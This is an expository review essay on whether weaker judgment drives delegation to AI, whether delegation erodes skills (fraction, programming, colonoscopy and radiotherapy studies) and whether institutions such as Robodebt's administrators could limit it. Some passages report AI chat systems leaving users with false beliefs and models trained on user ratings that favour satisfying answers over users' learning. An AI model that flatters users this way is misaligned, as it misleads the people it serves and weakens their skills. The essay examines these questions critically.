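The study of 401 online workers is valuable because they reported what they had actually used in the previous six months. The original researchers averaged use of writing assistants such as ChatGPT with use of image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed the data one tool at a time.

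The link between lower AI literacy and greater use appeared mostly for the less common tools. Controlling for age, income, general knowledge and a few other traits, each standard deviation increase in AI literacy was associated with about one-third lower odds of having tried one of those tools. For writing assistants, the odds were only 6% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the original study's control variables, people with lower AI literacy did use writing assistants somewhat more often, so the result for writing assistants depends on the choice of controls.

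Inouzhe Valdes concludes that less knowledgeable people try a wider range of AI products but do not necessarily use them more intensively. Most respondents had never tried the less common tools, so answers about those tools mainly show who had tried them. The conclusion is about adoption and leaves open whether less knowledgeable people check an AI's work less.

Careless answers could also produce this pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on the AI test and appear to have used several tools that most people have never tried. The effect would be weaker for writing assistants, since many attentive people use them too. An attention check at the start of the survey screened out four people, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

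### General knowledge and reasoning

Teenagers in Finland and the Netherlands became worse readers before 2022, but nobody has shown that people used to know more about AI. To link the earlier decline to delegation, a researcher therefore needs to show that people with weaker reading, reasoning or general knowledge, not just lower AI literacy, delegate more to AI.

The usage study tested people's knowledge with 20 questions on history, biology, geography and literature. People with lower scores reported using AI more often (a correlation of −0.24, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Much of this association overlapped with differences in AI literacy. With other traits held constant, people who got ten fewer answers right placed themselves about a quarter of a step higher on the five-step scale of how often they used AI. People who cared less about making their own choices also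 used AI slightly more. These results show differences in how much people used AI, not in whether they checked its answers.

Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments come closer to testing claim 2. Participants who reasoned less well about unfamiliar problems, disliked effortful thought or trusted AI more were more likely to follow the AI assistant's wrong advice. But the experimenters could vary the advice but not people's reasoning ability, and people who reason poorly may also differ in schooling, patience or interest in the task.

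### Handing over personal decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of lost judgment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the 2025 paper about gradual disempowerment.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, conversations in which someone handed over moral judgments, and conversations in which someone handed over personal decisions or actions. The last two kinds are delegation. In a severe case of handing over decisions, someone would ask Claude what to do in many parts of life and follow the answers. For each kind, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases.

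Milder cases were more common and depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with under 1% in software development. Some users asked for complete messages to a partner, sent them word for word, and came back for the next one. Others asked Claude whether they were in the wrong and accepted its answer. These users usually asked for Claude's judgment rather than having it imposed on them, and few argued with it.

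These figures do not measure how common delegation is in general, because the classification leaves out technical work. For example, it excludes letting Claude write a whole computer program, even though that is a lot of delegation.

The risk was higher among people who were in distress, emotionally attached to Claude, dependent on it or inclined to treat it as an authority. This suggests a version of claim 2 in which people of any ability delegate because they are temporarily unable to cope. About one conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. But the same AI model judged both the person's state and the risk from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation could raise both ratings.

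People with weak human support may also delegate more to AI. Among conversations with moderate or severe dependence on Claude, about a quarter involved people whose other support had collapsed, and some users dismissed therapy or family as useless. This resembles the decline-first argument on a small scale, since people turn to AI when human support has failed them. But most of the dependent users still had some support, and Sharma and colleagues do not report how common collapsed support is among all Claude users.

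Ratings from users show that the risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. A population's judgment is unlikely to change that much in a few months. New models, a different mix of users and a greater willingness to confide in Claude are more likely explanations, but the researchers could not separate their effects.

### Accuracy, cost and competition

People and firms may delegate to AI because it is good, because it is cheap, or because they have to keep up with competitors. If so, strong institutions would delegate too, and initial knowledge and judgment would have much less effect on who delegates.

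Anthropic found that businesses using Claude through its programming interface favoured the more expensive tasks. The company infers that the model's abilities and the value of the work matter much more than price. Price may still matter when compared with wages, because even a costly request can be far cheaper than an hour of an employee's time.

Sharma and colleagues add a step to the argument about competition. Before AI systems compete directly with people, people who work with AI will compete with people who work without it. If the teams with AI are faster or cheaper, they will win business even when their work reflects human values less well. A law firm with excellent lawyers would face the same pressure as a mediocre one. This is plausible and fits the rapid delegation by Anthropic's own researchers, but Sharma and colleagues argue for it without measuring it.

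Product design also seems to affect how much people delegate to AI. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares Claude Code with Claude's chat and office products. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in the chat and office products and a single instruction in Claude Code. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decided for itself, Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher, and about two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. A gap remained when the researchers compared conversations that used the same model. The products attract different people, so design may not be the whole cause. But someone who moves from chat to Claude Code can start delegating more without becoming less capable.

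The same report includes a survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Those who used it in the most automated way were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. Their optimism doesn't suggest that they delegate because they can't cope, although heavy users of a product may well be biased in its favour.

### When it is reasonable to defer

It can be sensible for people who know less to delegate more. Suppose a housing office has a model that judges applicants' eligibility correctly in 85% of cases. A new caseworker is right in 70% of cases and an experienced one in 90%. If their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model will be right in 71% of its disagreements with the new caseworker but only 39% of its disagreements with the experienced one. So when they disagree with the model, the new caseworker should usually defer to it, but the experienced one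 should not.

If the model's accuracy improves to 95%, it will be right in 68% of its disagreements with the experienced caseworker as well. With these invented numbers, weaker judgment leads to more delegation while AI is moderately accurate, and the difference shrinks as AI improves. A gap in delegation between strong and weak staff that appeared in a 2024 study might not appear in a 2027 one.

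Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the "track-record" argument for complete deference. On this argument, people should replace their own reasons with the verdict of an AI that reliably outperforms them, because mixing in their own views would only make them less accurate. Lange objects that even a very reliable system can miss something the user knows, that it shows no hesitation when it is wrong, and that people can come to believe, because of its general success, that it has already considered everything.

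Lange proposes that users treat an AI's answer as one strong reason among others. They should normally follow it, but hold back when the question is outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable, when there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, when an equally reliable person or system disagrees, or when they know something relevant that the AI probably did not consider.

The new caseworker has the best reason to follow the model but is the least likely to notice when one of these exceptions arises. The office can make up for this by employing auditors or getting a second opinion on a sample of files. Whether deference is reasonable therefore depends partly on the institution's knowledge and judgment, even when individual staff know little.

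### How success encourages more delegation

Each good result gives people a reason to check less next time, and how quickly they stop checking may depend on how many errors they catch. Suppose the model makes ten mistakes in 200 cases, and the experienced caseworker notices five while the new one notices one. The model will seem 97.5% accurate to the experienced caseworker and 99.5% accurate to the new one. If both check less as their trust grows, the new caseworker will cut back sooner. Weaker judgment would then cause greater delegation, even among people who don't see AI as magical.

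Existing research supports parts of this account. An experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, cited by Inouzhe Valdes, found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than the human alternative. Visible errors can therefore reduce delegation, sometimes too much. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it. Users seem to rate conversations poorly when they notice a mistake, but sometimes rate them well when they don't.

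Success does not always lead people to delegate more. Long-standing Claude users got better results than newcomers but still worked more closely with it. Nobody has followed the same users for long enough to see whether those who miss more errors start checking its work less.

### From individuals to whole societies

None of these studies improved or weakened people's judgment and then measured what they delegated, so none shows that poor judgment causes delegation. The causation could also run the other way, with heavy AI use weakening skill. The evidence that weaker reasoners accept more AI errors is fairly direct, but an unmeasured difference between people could still explain that link.

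A link among individuals may also fail to hold for whole societies. Anthropic found, for example, that users had more success with their tasks in American states where they wrote more sophisticated messages, but less success in countries where they did so. The company suggests that users in well-educated countries attempt harder tasks.

Managers, rather than average members of the public, also make many of the decisions to delegate. A hospital's managers decide whether a model will read its scans, and their judgment matters more than the town's reading scores. A society in which most people read badly could still delegate cautiously if its managers, auditors and regulators were good at their jobs. Competition could also lead firms to delegate recklessly, however well the population reads, if it left them no time to check.

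Claim 2 is plausible for individuals, especially as a claim about who accepts an AI's mistakes. The only direct comparison of societies is between countries, and users tend to delegate more fully in countries with lower use. That comparison covers only people who already use Claude, so it cannot show whether a general decline in knowledge or judgment made a society delegate more.

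## Whether delegating to AI weakens skill and judgment

Claim 3, that delegation lowers capacity, has better experimental support than claim 2, but most of the experiments covered very short periods. In several randomised trials, people who had used AI to get answers did worse once it was taken away than people who had never had it. The evidence that AI erodes skills people already have is weaker, and two studies of the same medical procedure had conflicting results. The effect also depends a lot on how the AI helps. Students whose AI gave them hints or questions instead of answers usually learned as much as other students, and sometimes more.

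### How delegation could cost people a skill

Cognitive offloading, one of the three routes to decline that Yang and colleagues describe, covers anything from writing a shopping list to asking a chatbot to solve an equation. It saves effort now, but someone who asks the chatbot misses the practice of solving the equation.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two ways in which relying on AI could reinforce itself. People who are used to getting answers in seconds may find ordinary work slow and tiresome by comparison, which makes asking the AI again more attractive. They also don't find out what they can and can't do if they never struggle through a problem alone. For example, a caseworker who has approved 500 of a model's rankings may sincerely believe they could have produced them.

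People who do badly without AI may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may just not be trying hard that day. A caseworker who ranked housing applicants for ten years and then left it to a model could lose the skill, while a new caseworker who has only approved the model's rankings would never have learned it. Either might give up early on a difficult file one afternoon when the model is down, then work normally the next morning. The difference matters because low effort can pass quickly, while a generation that never learns a skill lowers a society's capacity for as long as its members hold those jobs.

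Some people suspect that relying on AI is weakening their own skills. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, most participants said that learning through AI was shallower than learning by reading and by trial and error. One expected "never [to] be as good at programming" as people who grew up without AI. Interviews can't show how good these developers would have become without AI, so trials are better evidence.

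### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues paid American adults to solve fraction problems online. In their first experiment, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for 12 problems. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The whole session took about 13 minutes.

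The people who had used AI got 57% of the last three problems right, while those who had worked alone throughout got 74% right. The AI users also skipped more problems, even though there was no penalty for wrong answers.

That experiment was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. This rule removed 26% of the group without AI but 3% of the group with it, so the weaker participants who remained were mostly in the AI group. In a second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on three problems that everyone attempted unaided at the start. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the AI group lost the chatbot. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. A third experiment used reading questions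 from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test, with five questions before the AI was removed and three after.

| Experiment | People analysed | Right answers after AI removed (AI group / comparison group) | Problems skipped (AI group / comparison group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, corrected version | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (could be chance) |
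| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

These experiments can't show that AI destroys an existing skill, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes. The AI group had less practice that day, and some of them gave up sooner. Giving up accounts for at most about half of the missing correct answers, even assuming they would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

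The harm seemed to depend on how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had used it mainly to get answers got 65% right afterwards. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76% right, about the same as the comparison group's 77%. But those who said they hadn't used the AI at all got 89% right. Leaving it unused wouldn't have made them better at fractions, so abler or more motivated people had probably chosen to do without it. The same kind of selection could explain part of the low score among the answer-seekers, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage or that asking for hints is harmless. The groups had done about equally well on the opening problems, but there were only three and they were easy, so differences between the groups may not have shown up.

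### Students and programmers learning something new

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with AI in real mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the set-up. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute sessions, each with a lecture, practice and an unaided exam. Some students practised with their textbooks and notes, some with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and some with GPT Tutor, which had instructions from teachers to give step-by-step hints and withhold the answer.

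During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as the textbook students, but the GPT Base students scored 17% lower. The students were learning the material for the first time, so the GPT Base group's lower score means they learned less, not that they lost knowledge they already had. Low effort is also a less likely explanation here than in the online experiments, since the exam counted towards the students' grades.

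GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and many students copied whatever it gave them. GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to give hints, so comparing the two chatbots can't show how much harm came from getting answers and how much from getting wrong ones. The experiments by Liu and colleagues help separate the two, because their assistant had the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which reduces one source of harm but also makes copying more tempting.

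The students who used GPT Base wrongly thought they had learned as much as their classmates, and those who used GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better than the textbook group. A chatbot can evidently make people overestimate their ability even when it doesn't harm their learning.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with 52 working programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%. The AI group was also not significantly faster at the tasks.

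The largest gap was on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for those with AI) and had to work out the causes themselves. If so, using AI deprived programmers of the experience they need to supervise AI-written code.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to check and fix their code. They took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven people asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Two had the assistant write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These scores are only suggestive, because the groups were small and participants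 chose how to use the assistant. But the two who scored 86% delegated about as much work as the four who scored 39%, and differed in how closely they examined the assistant's code.

The AI users in this trial reported learning less than the other group did, and a few said they had been lazy. They had little reason to learn Trio, since they were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible. A programmer who needed the library for their job might have used the assistant differently.

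In early pilots for the trial, about 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and around a quarter still did so after stronger warnings. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. The same problem affects any online study of this kind. Liu and colleagues had asked their online participants not to use outside help, and secret use of AI could have distorted their results in either direction.

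*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) received far more publicity than any of these trials but contributes less. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, and found the weakest connections between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. Only 18 people returned for the session where participants switched conditions. Liu and colleagues list it among the studies limited by small samples. A more basic objection is that we would expect a brain to do less while a machine does the writing, and we can't infer from this what the person can do afterwards.

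### Doctors who already had the skill

Testing whether AI erodes a skill requires studying people who already have that skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, whose hospitals had introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen. They compared examinations done before the software was introduced with examinations done without it afterwards.

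*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that across 1,443 examinations, the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If AI caused that fall, doctors working alone were missing adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would once have found one.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software. The patients may have changed between the two periods, the doctors may have been busier, or the examinations they did without AI may have involved different kinds of cases. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a sign of a possible effect that needs further testing.

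Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first period and the last. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it.

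The Norwegian study is larger, and its before-and-after comparison was planned in advance, but it doesn't refute the earlier one. For experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%. The study also left out the smallest growths. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, including those of 5 millimetres or less, so a loss of vigilance might show up there first. And the Norwegian doctors typically did only 100 to 300 examinations with AI, which may be too few to change habits built up over a career. Like the earlier study, the Norwegian one had no comparison group that never used AI.

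Pedersen and colleagues had expected the software to teach doctors. Less experienced doctors found more growths while using it (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but the adjusted figures showed no lasting gain once it was gone. AI helped them temporarily, without building or damaging their skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported a more hopeful result: trainees who had learned with AI did better in their later examinations. But that study used past records from only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have skewed the result.

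*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists as evidence that early productivity gains came with "a gradual erosion of expertise". The study, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), supports a weaker conclusion. It followed 42 doctors, physicists, treatment planners and administrators at a hospital group that had begun using AI to plan radiation treatment. The software proposed a dose for each part of the body, and staff adjusted it. Planning became 15% faster.

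After a few months, some staff grew uneasy. One planner who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two. A senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three planners said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

Ehsan and colleagues never measured anyone's skill before and after. The nearest thing to a test was an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of planners made a plan without AI and took longer than they once had. Many participants also thought AI had come to sideline or replace them, which could have biased their reports. The researchers also changed the software partway through, adding a display of who had altered each plan and why. The paper is inconsistent in places, listing twelve physicists but quoting a fourteenth. Still, people who had mostly stopped planning by hand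 very likely became slower at it. The study does not show how large the loss was, or whether a few weeks of practice would have reversed it.

Some staff acted before they knew whether using the AI would weaken their skills. One made at least one plan a week without it. A physicist ran a weekly contest to predict the software's output before anyone saw it, and the closest guess won a free coffee.

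### When AI improves learning or beliefs

AI can also leave people better able to work alone. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a 2024 experiment with 274 participants. People who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. Gains from help written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's help.

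In *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, Gousopoulos (2026) compared three ways of teaching 270 secondary students to reason about climate policy. One group investigated the subject with an AI that responded with questions, demands for evidence and objections but would not make the decision. Another did the same investigation with printed prompts and a teacher's help, and a third had ordinary lessons. All three improved, and the AI group improved most. The comparison with the printed prompts helps separate the effect of the AI from that of a good exercise. But Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, so an unusually good teacher or a keen class could account for some of the difference.

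In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a system built for teaching produced immediate gains about half a standard deviation larger than those from a plain AI assistant. Its advantage over an AI set up to act as a teacher was smaller and could have been due to chance. These comparisons show that design matters, but because everyone had some form of AI, they don't show that any of the systems works better than studying without one.

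AI can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, a much longer follow-up than in the studies by Liu, Bastani, Shen and their colleagues. But the researchers had told the AI to argue against the theories, and an AI with other instructions could use the same skill to spread them. The participants' beliefs also became more accurate without the participants necessarily getting better at checking claims themselves.

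Offloading may also free people for harder work. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, described by Sánchez, AI cut scan-reading work by 44%, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Radiologists could spend the time saved on difficult scans, but a hospital could also give them more routine ones. The junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* are a more direct example. In 12 of 13 accounts, they asked AI instead of colleagues how to write a piece of code or which library to choose. They still asked senior colleagues about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of the software.

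### Features that separate harm from benefit

The clearest difference is whether the person still has to do the part of the task that teaches the skill. GPT Tutor made students attempt the next step, while GPT Base let them skip it. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged students, likewise credits a design that barred the AI from giving answers and had it prompt students to reflect on their strategy.

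People can learn from seeing a solution. Students have always learned from worked examples, and the two programmers who questioned the AI about its code did better than those who asked only about concepts. Seeing a solution seems to do harm when people stop working on the problem once they have the answer, like those who typed "answer?" and moved on to the next fraction.

Checking the AI's claims probably matters too. In Gousopoulos's study, students who more often compared those claims with the sources improved more. This is only a correlation, since diligent students may both check more and learn more. The students had also had a short lesson on why a fluent answer can be wrong. Regular practice at the whole task, as in the cancer specialists' weekly plan without AI, is another sensible precaution, but nobody has tested how much practice is enough.

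A good design protects only the people who use it, and a student who finds GPT Tutor annoying can open an ordinary chatbot instead. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers, as most of the AI group did in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. For this reason, Liu and colleagues expect optional "Socratic" modes to help only at the margins. Denton and colleagues trace the problem to companies training their models on users' ratings, which favor answers that satisfy users now and are a poor measure of what those users can do next month. If they are right, the harmful kind of use will remain the default unless companies, schools or employers have a reason to change it.

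### From a worse test score to a society's decline

These trials can't supply the yearly rate of loss that a model such as Sahoo's requires. Liu and colleagues tested people after 15 minutes, immediately after removing the AI. If each such session lowered people's lasting ability by 6 percentage points, two weeks of homework would leave them unable to do fractions. Most of the effect must therefore fade or stop growing, and nobody knows how much remains. Some of the effect may persist, since Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework.

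Longer studies have not yet settled whether the effects of AI use accumulate. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference between the effects of longer and shorter periods of AI use, but differences between studies could easily hide a modest trend. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that better evidence is scarce because researchers can measure learning only in small trials, while AI companies can observe millions of users but can't see what they are learning. The paper explicitly does not argue that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

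Whether lost skills can be recovered is just as uncertain. The Norwegian doctors showed no significant decline to recover from, and Ehsan and colleagues didn't follow their planners through a period without AI. It would be more serious for a society if a generation never acquired a skill and the people who could have taught it retired. An experienced endoscopist who is out of practice can practise again, but a hospital where nobody ever learned to work without the software would first need to find a teacher.

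It also isn't obvious that every lost skill is worth keeping. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that people have always handed memory and calculation to tools, and that this often reorganised mental work instead of weakening it. They worry less about deskilling than about "unstructured delegation", in which AI takes over evaluation and people don't develop a new role. In the randomised trial of colonoscopy, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%, a bigger gain than the 6-point loss that Budzyń and colleagues reported when doctors worked without it. If both figures hold, patients are better off on balance as long as the software works and is switched on.

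As AI improves, people's own skill at a task adds less to routine results. In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors scored 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Human skill still matters when AI is wrong. In other experiments in the same review, doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. But even a skilled doctor will find it hard to stay alert for errors if they almost never see the software make one.

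Hospitals can also catch some failures through outside testing. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The weakness had gone unnoticed in everyday care, where each doctor saw only a few predictions at a time. Outside evaluators can make up for some lost individual skill, but none of the trials tested whether delegation weakens the evaluators' skills too.

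## Whether institutions had lost the capacity to limit delegation

An agency can limit what it hands over to AI only if someone notices bad results and has the power to act on them. If governments, courts and the press had lost that ability before AI spread, claim 1 would be true where it matters most, even if teenagers could still read well. The American evidence that proponents of the decline-first view cite does not show such a loss. Two scandals over automated welfare decisions, in Australia and the Netherlands, are more informative. In both countries some checks were already weak, automation weakened others, and outsiders needed years to stop the harm.

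### The American news media

From 1949 the Fairness Doctrine of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, required them to cover controversial public issues and to air contrasting views. The FCC dropped the doctrine in 1987, arguing that it discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. The government also loosened limits on ownership. In 1953 the FCC had limited each company to seven AM radio, seven FM radio and seven television stations. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed the national cap on how many radio stations a company could own. Proponents of the decline-first view argue that news organisations came to pursue audience engagement and the interests of a few large owners instead of informing the public.

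These changes in rules and ownership don't by themselves show a change in what people could find out. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, found that many AM stations switched to news and talk after the repeal, which increased coverage of public affairs, though not necessarily its balance. The doctrine never applied to newspapers. When Pew compared what Americans knew about current affairs in 1989 and 2007, it found little change.

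Local newspapers provide better evidence for claim 1. Gao, Lee and Murphy compared American counties that lost a local newspaper with similar counties that did not in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020). After a closure, local governments paid interest rates 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points higher, apparently because lenders expected officials to manage money worse without reporters watching. This difference comes close to measuring whether a local government catches its mistakes, and the closures happened before ChatGPT existed. But the effect is small, and newspapers closed largely because advertising moved online, which had little to do with the decisions of 1987 and 1996.

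### Whose preferences American policy follows

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policies proposed from 1981 to 2002. They estimated how many Americans at middle incomes and at the 90th income percentile supported each one, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that a majority generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites or organised interests. Proponents of the decline-first view take this to show that the government already works for a minority.

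Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, however. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), re-examined the same 1,779 policies and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of them, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and the middle 87 times, a gap that chance could easily produce. The affluent had a clearer advantage in getting new policies adopted. Proposals that only they favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle favoured. The poor did worse than either group, mostly because the other two blocked policies the poor wanted.

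Two years earlier, Enns had argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that policy ends up about where it would if politicians followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied that the two groups' preferences overlapped too little for middle-income Americans to be satisfied with what they got. In a rejoinder, *Reconsidering the Middle*, Enns agreed that "democracy by coincidence" could still be worrying. People who get their way only because richer people agree with them have little protection if the two groups come to want different things, as they could over AI.

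The newest reply challenges the statistics. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens looked only at policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026) argues in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* that this step hides the influence of the poor. Policies that the affluent like more than the poor do tend to pass more often. Because of how Gilens selected them, they also tend to have lower support among the poor. When they are combined with policies that the poor like more, support among the poor seems to make no difference, even though it raises a policy's chances within each group of policies, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox.

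Enns tested the explanation by simulating a country in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence. Gilens's method still gave an effect of 0.49 for the rich and about zero for the poor, almost the same as in the real data. When Enns accounted for the difference between the two groups of policies, the estimates from the real data became 0.31 for the rich and 0.33 for the poor.

Enns warns that these data cannot show whether influence is equal, and that they cannot measure the influence of the very rich at all. The affluent in the data are families at the 90th percentile, who earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?*, Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed, since policies still pass more often when the affluent want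 them more than others do. Enns doubts that this shows an advantage for the affluent, because the pattern includes unpopular policies that most of them oppose.

Even if Gilens and Page were right, their finding would be about who has power over policy, not whether institutions can detect their own errors. A government could follow the median voter's wishes perfectly and still not notice that its water tests were faulty. Their headline result also pools 22 years of data, so it cannot show whether responsiveness to voters was declining.

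Gilens and Page found that even when a fairly large majority wants change, it usually doesn't get it, because the American political system favours the status quo. Limiting what agencies delegate would often require a new law, which would face the same obstacles. But the framers of the Constitution deliberately created many of these obstacles, so their existence is poor evidence that the ability to correct mistakes has recently declined.

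### Sahoo's budget figures

Sahoo's historical test at least covers change over time. It uses federal prevention spending, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 (in 2020 dollars). Prevention includes preparedness and long-term planning, while disaster relief and stimulus packages count as crisis response. Sahoo describes the fall as one from about 86% to about 52% of total federal spending.

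Those percentages cannot be right. If $150 billion were 86% of the federal budget, the government would have spent about $174 billion in 2007. It spent about $2.7 trillion, or roughly $3.4 trillion in 2020 dollars. The 2024 figures imply total spending of $177 billion, but the government spent about $5.6 trillion in the same dollars. Sahoo's prevention figures are therefore about 4% of the federal budget in 2007 and under 2% in 2024.

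Sahoo probably divided prevention by the sum of the two categories. If so, crisis spending rose from about $24 billion to about $85 billion while the sum hardly changed. The case could then support the narrower claim that, within a selected group of programmes, money moved from prevention to emergencies and had not moved back by 2024. But Sahoo does not list the programmes, so a reader cannot tell whether agencies did less prevention or whether a few large items expired or changed category. The case also includes no measure of AI use, so it cannot test claim 2 any more than it can test claim 3.

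### Robodebt

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It used arithmetic, not AI, but it delegated a judgment to a machine on a very large scale. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year. The system would then calculate a debt, as if the person had hidden income while on benefits.

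Some checks were weak before the automated system started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law. The royal commission into the scheme found that the proposal still went to cabinet in 2015 with an assurance that it needed no new legislation. In the same year, the government stopped funding the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that had published guidance on automated decisions in 2004.

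Automation then removed the most important check. The department had matched its records with tax data for years, but a compliance officer usually looked into each mismatch and could ask an employer for payslips, which kept the work to about 20,000 cases a year. The new system could start that many in a week, and it left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips from years before. The department's capacity fell as soon as reading payslips stopped being part of the job, even if staff still knew how to do it. Delegation reduced capacity more directly here than through the gradual loss of skill found in experiments on students and doctors.

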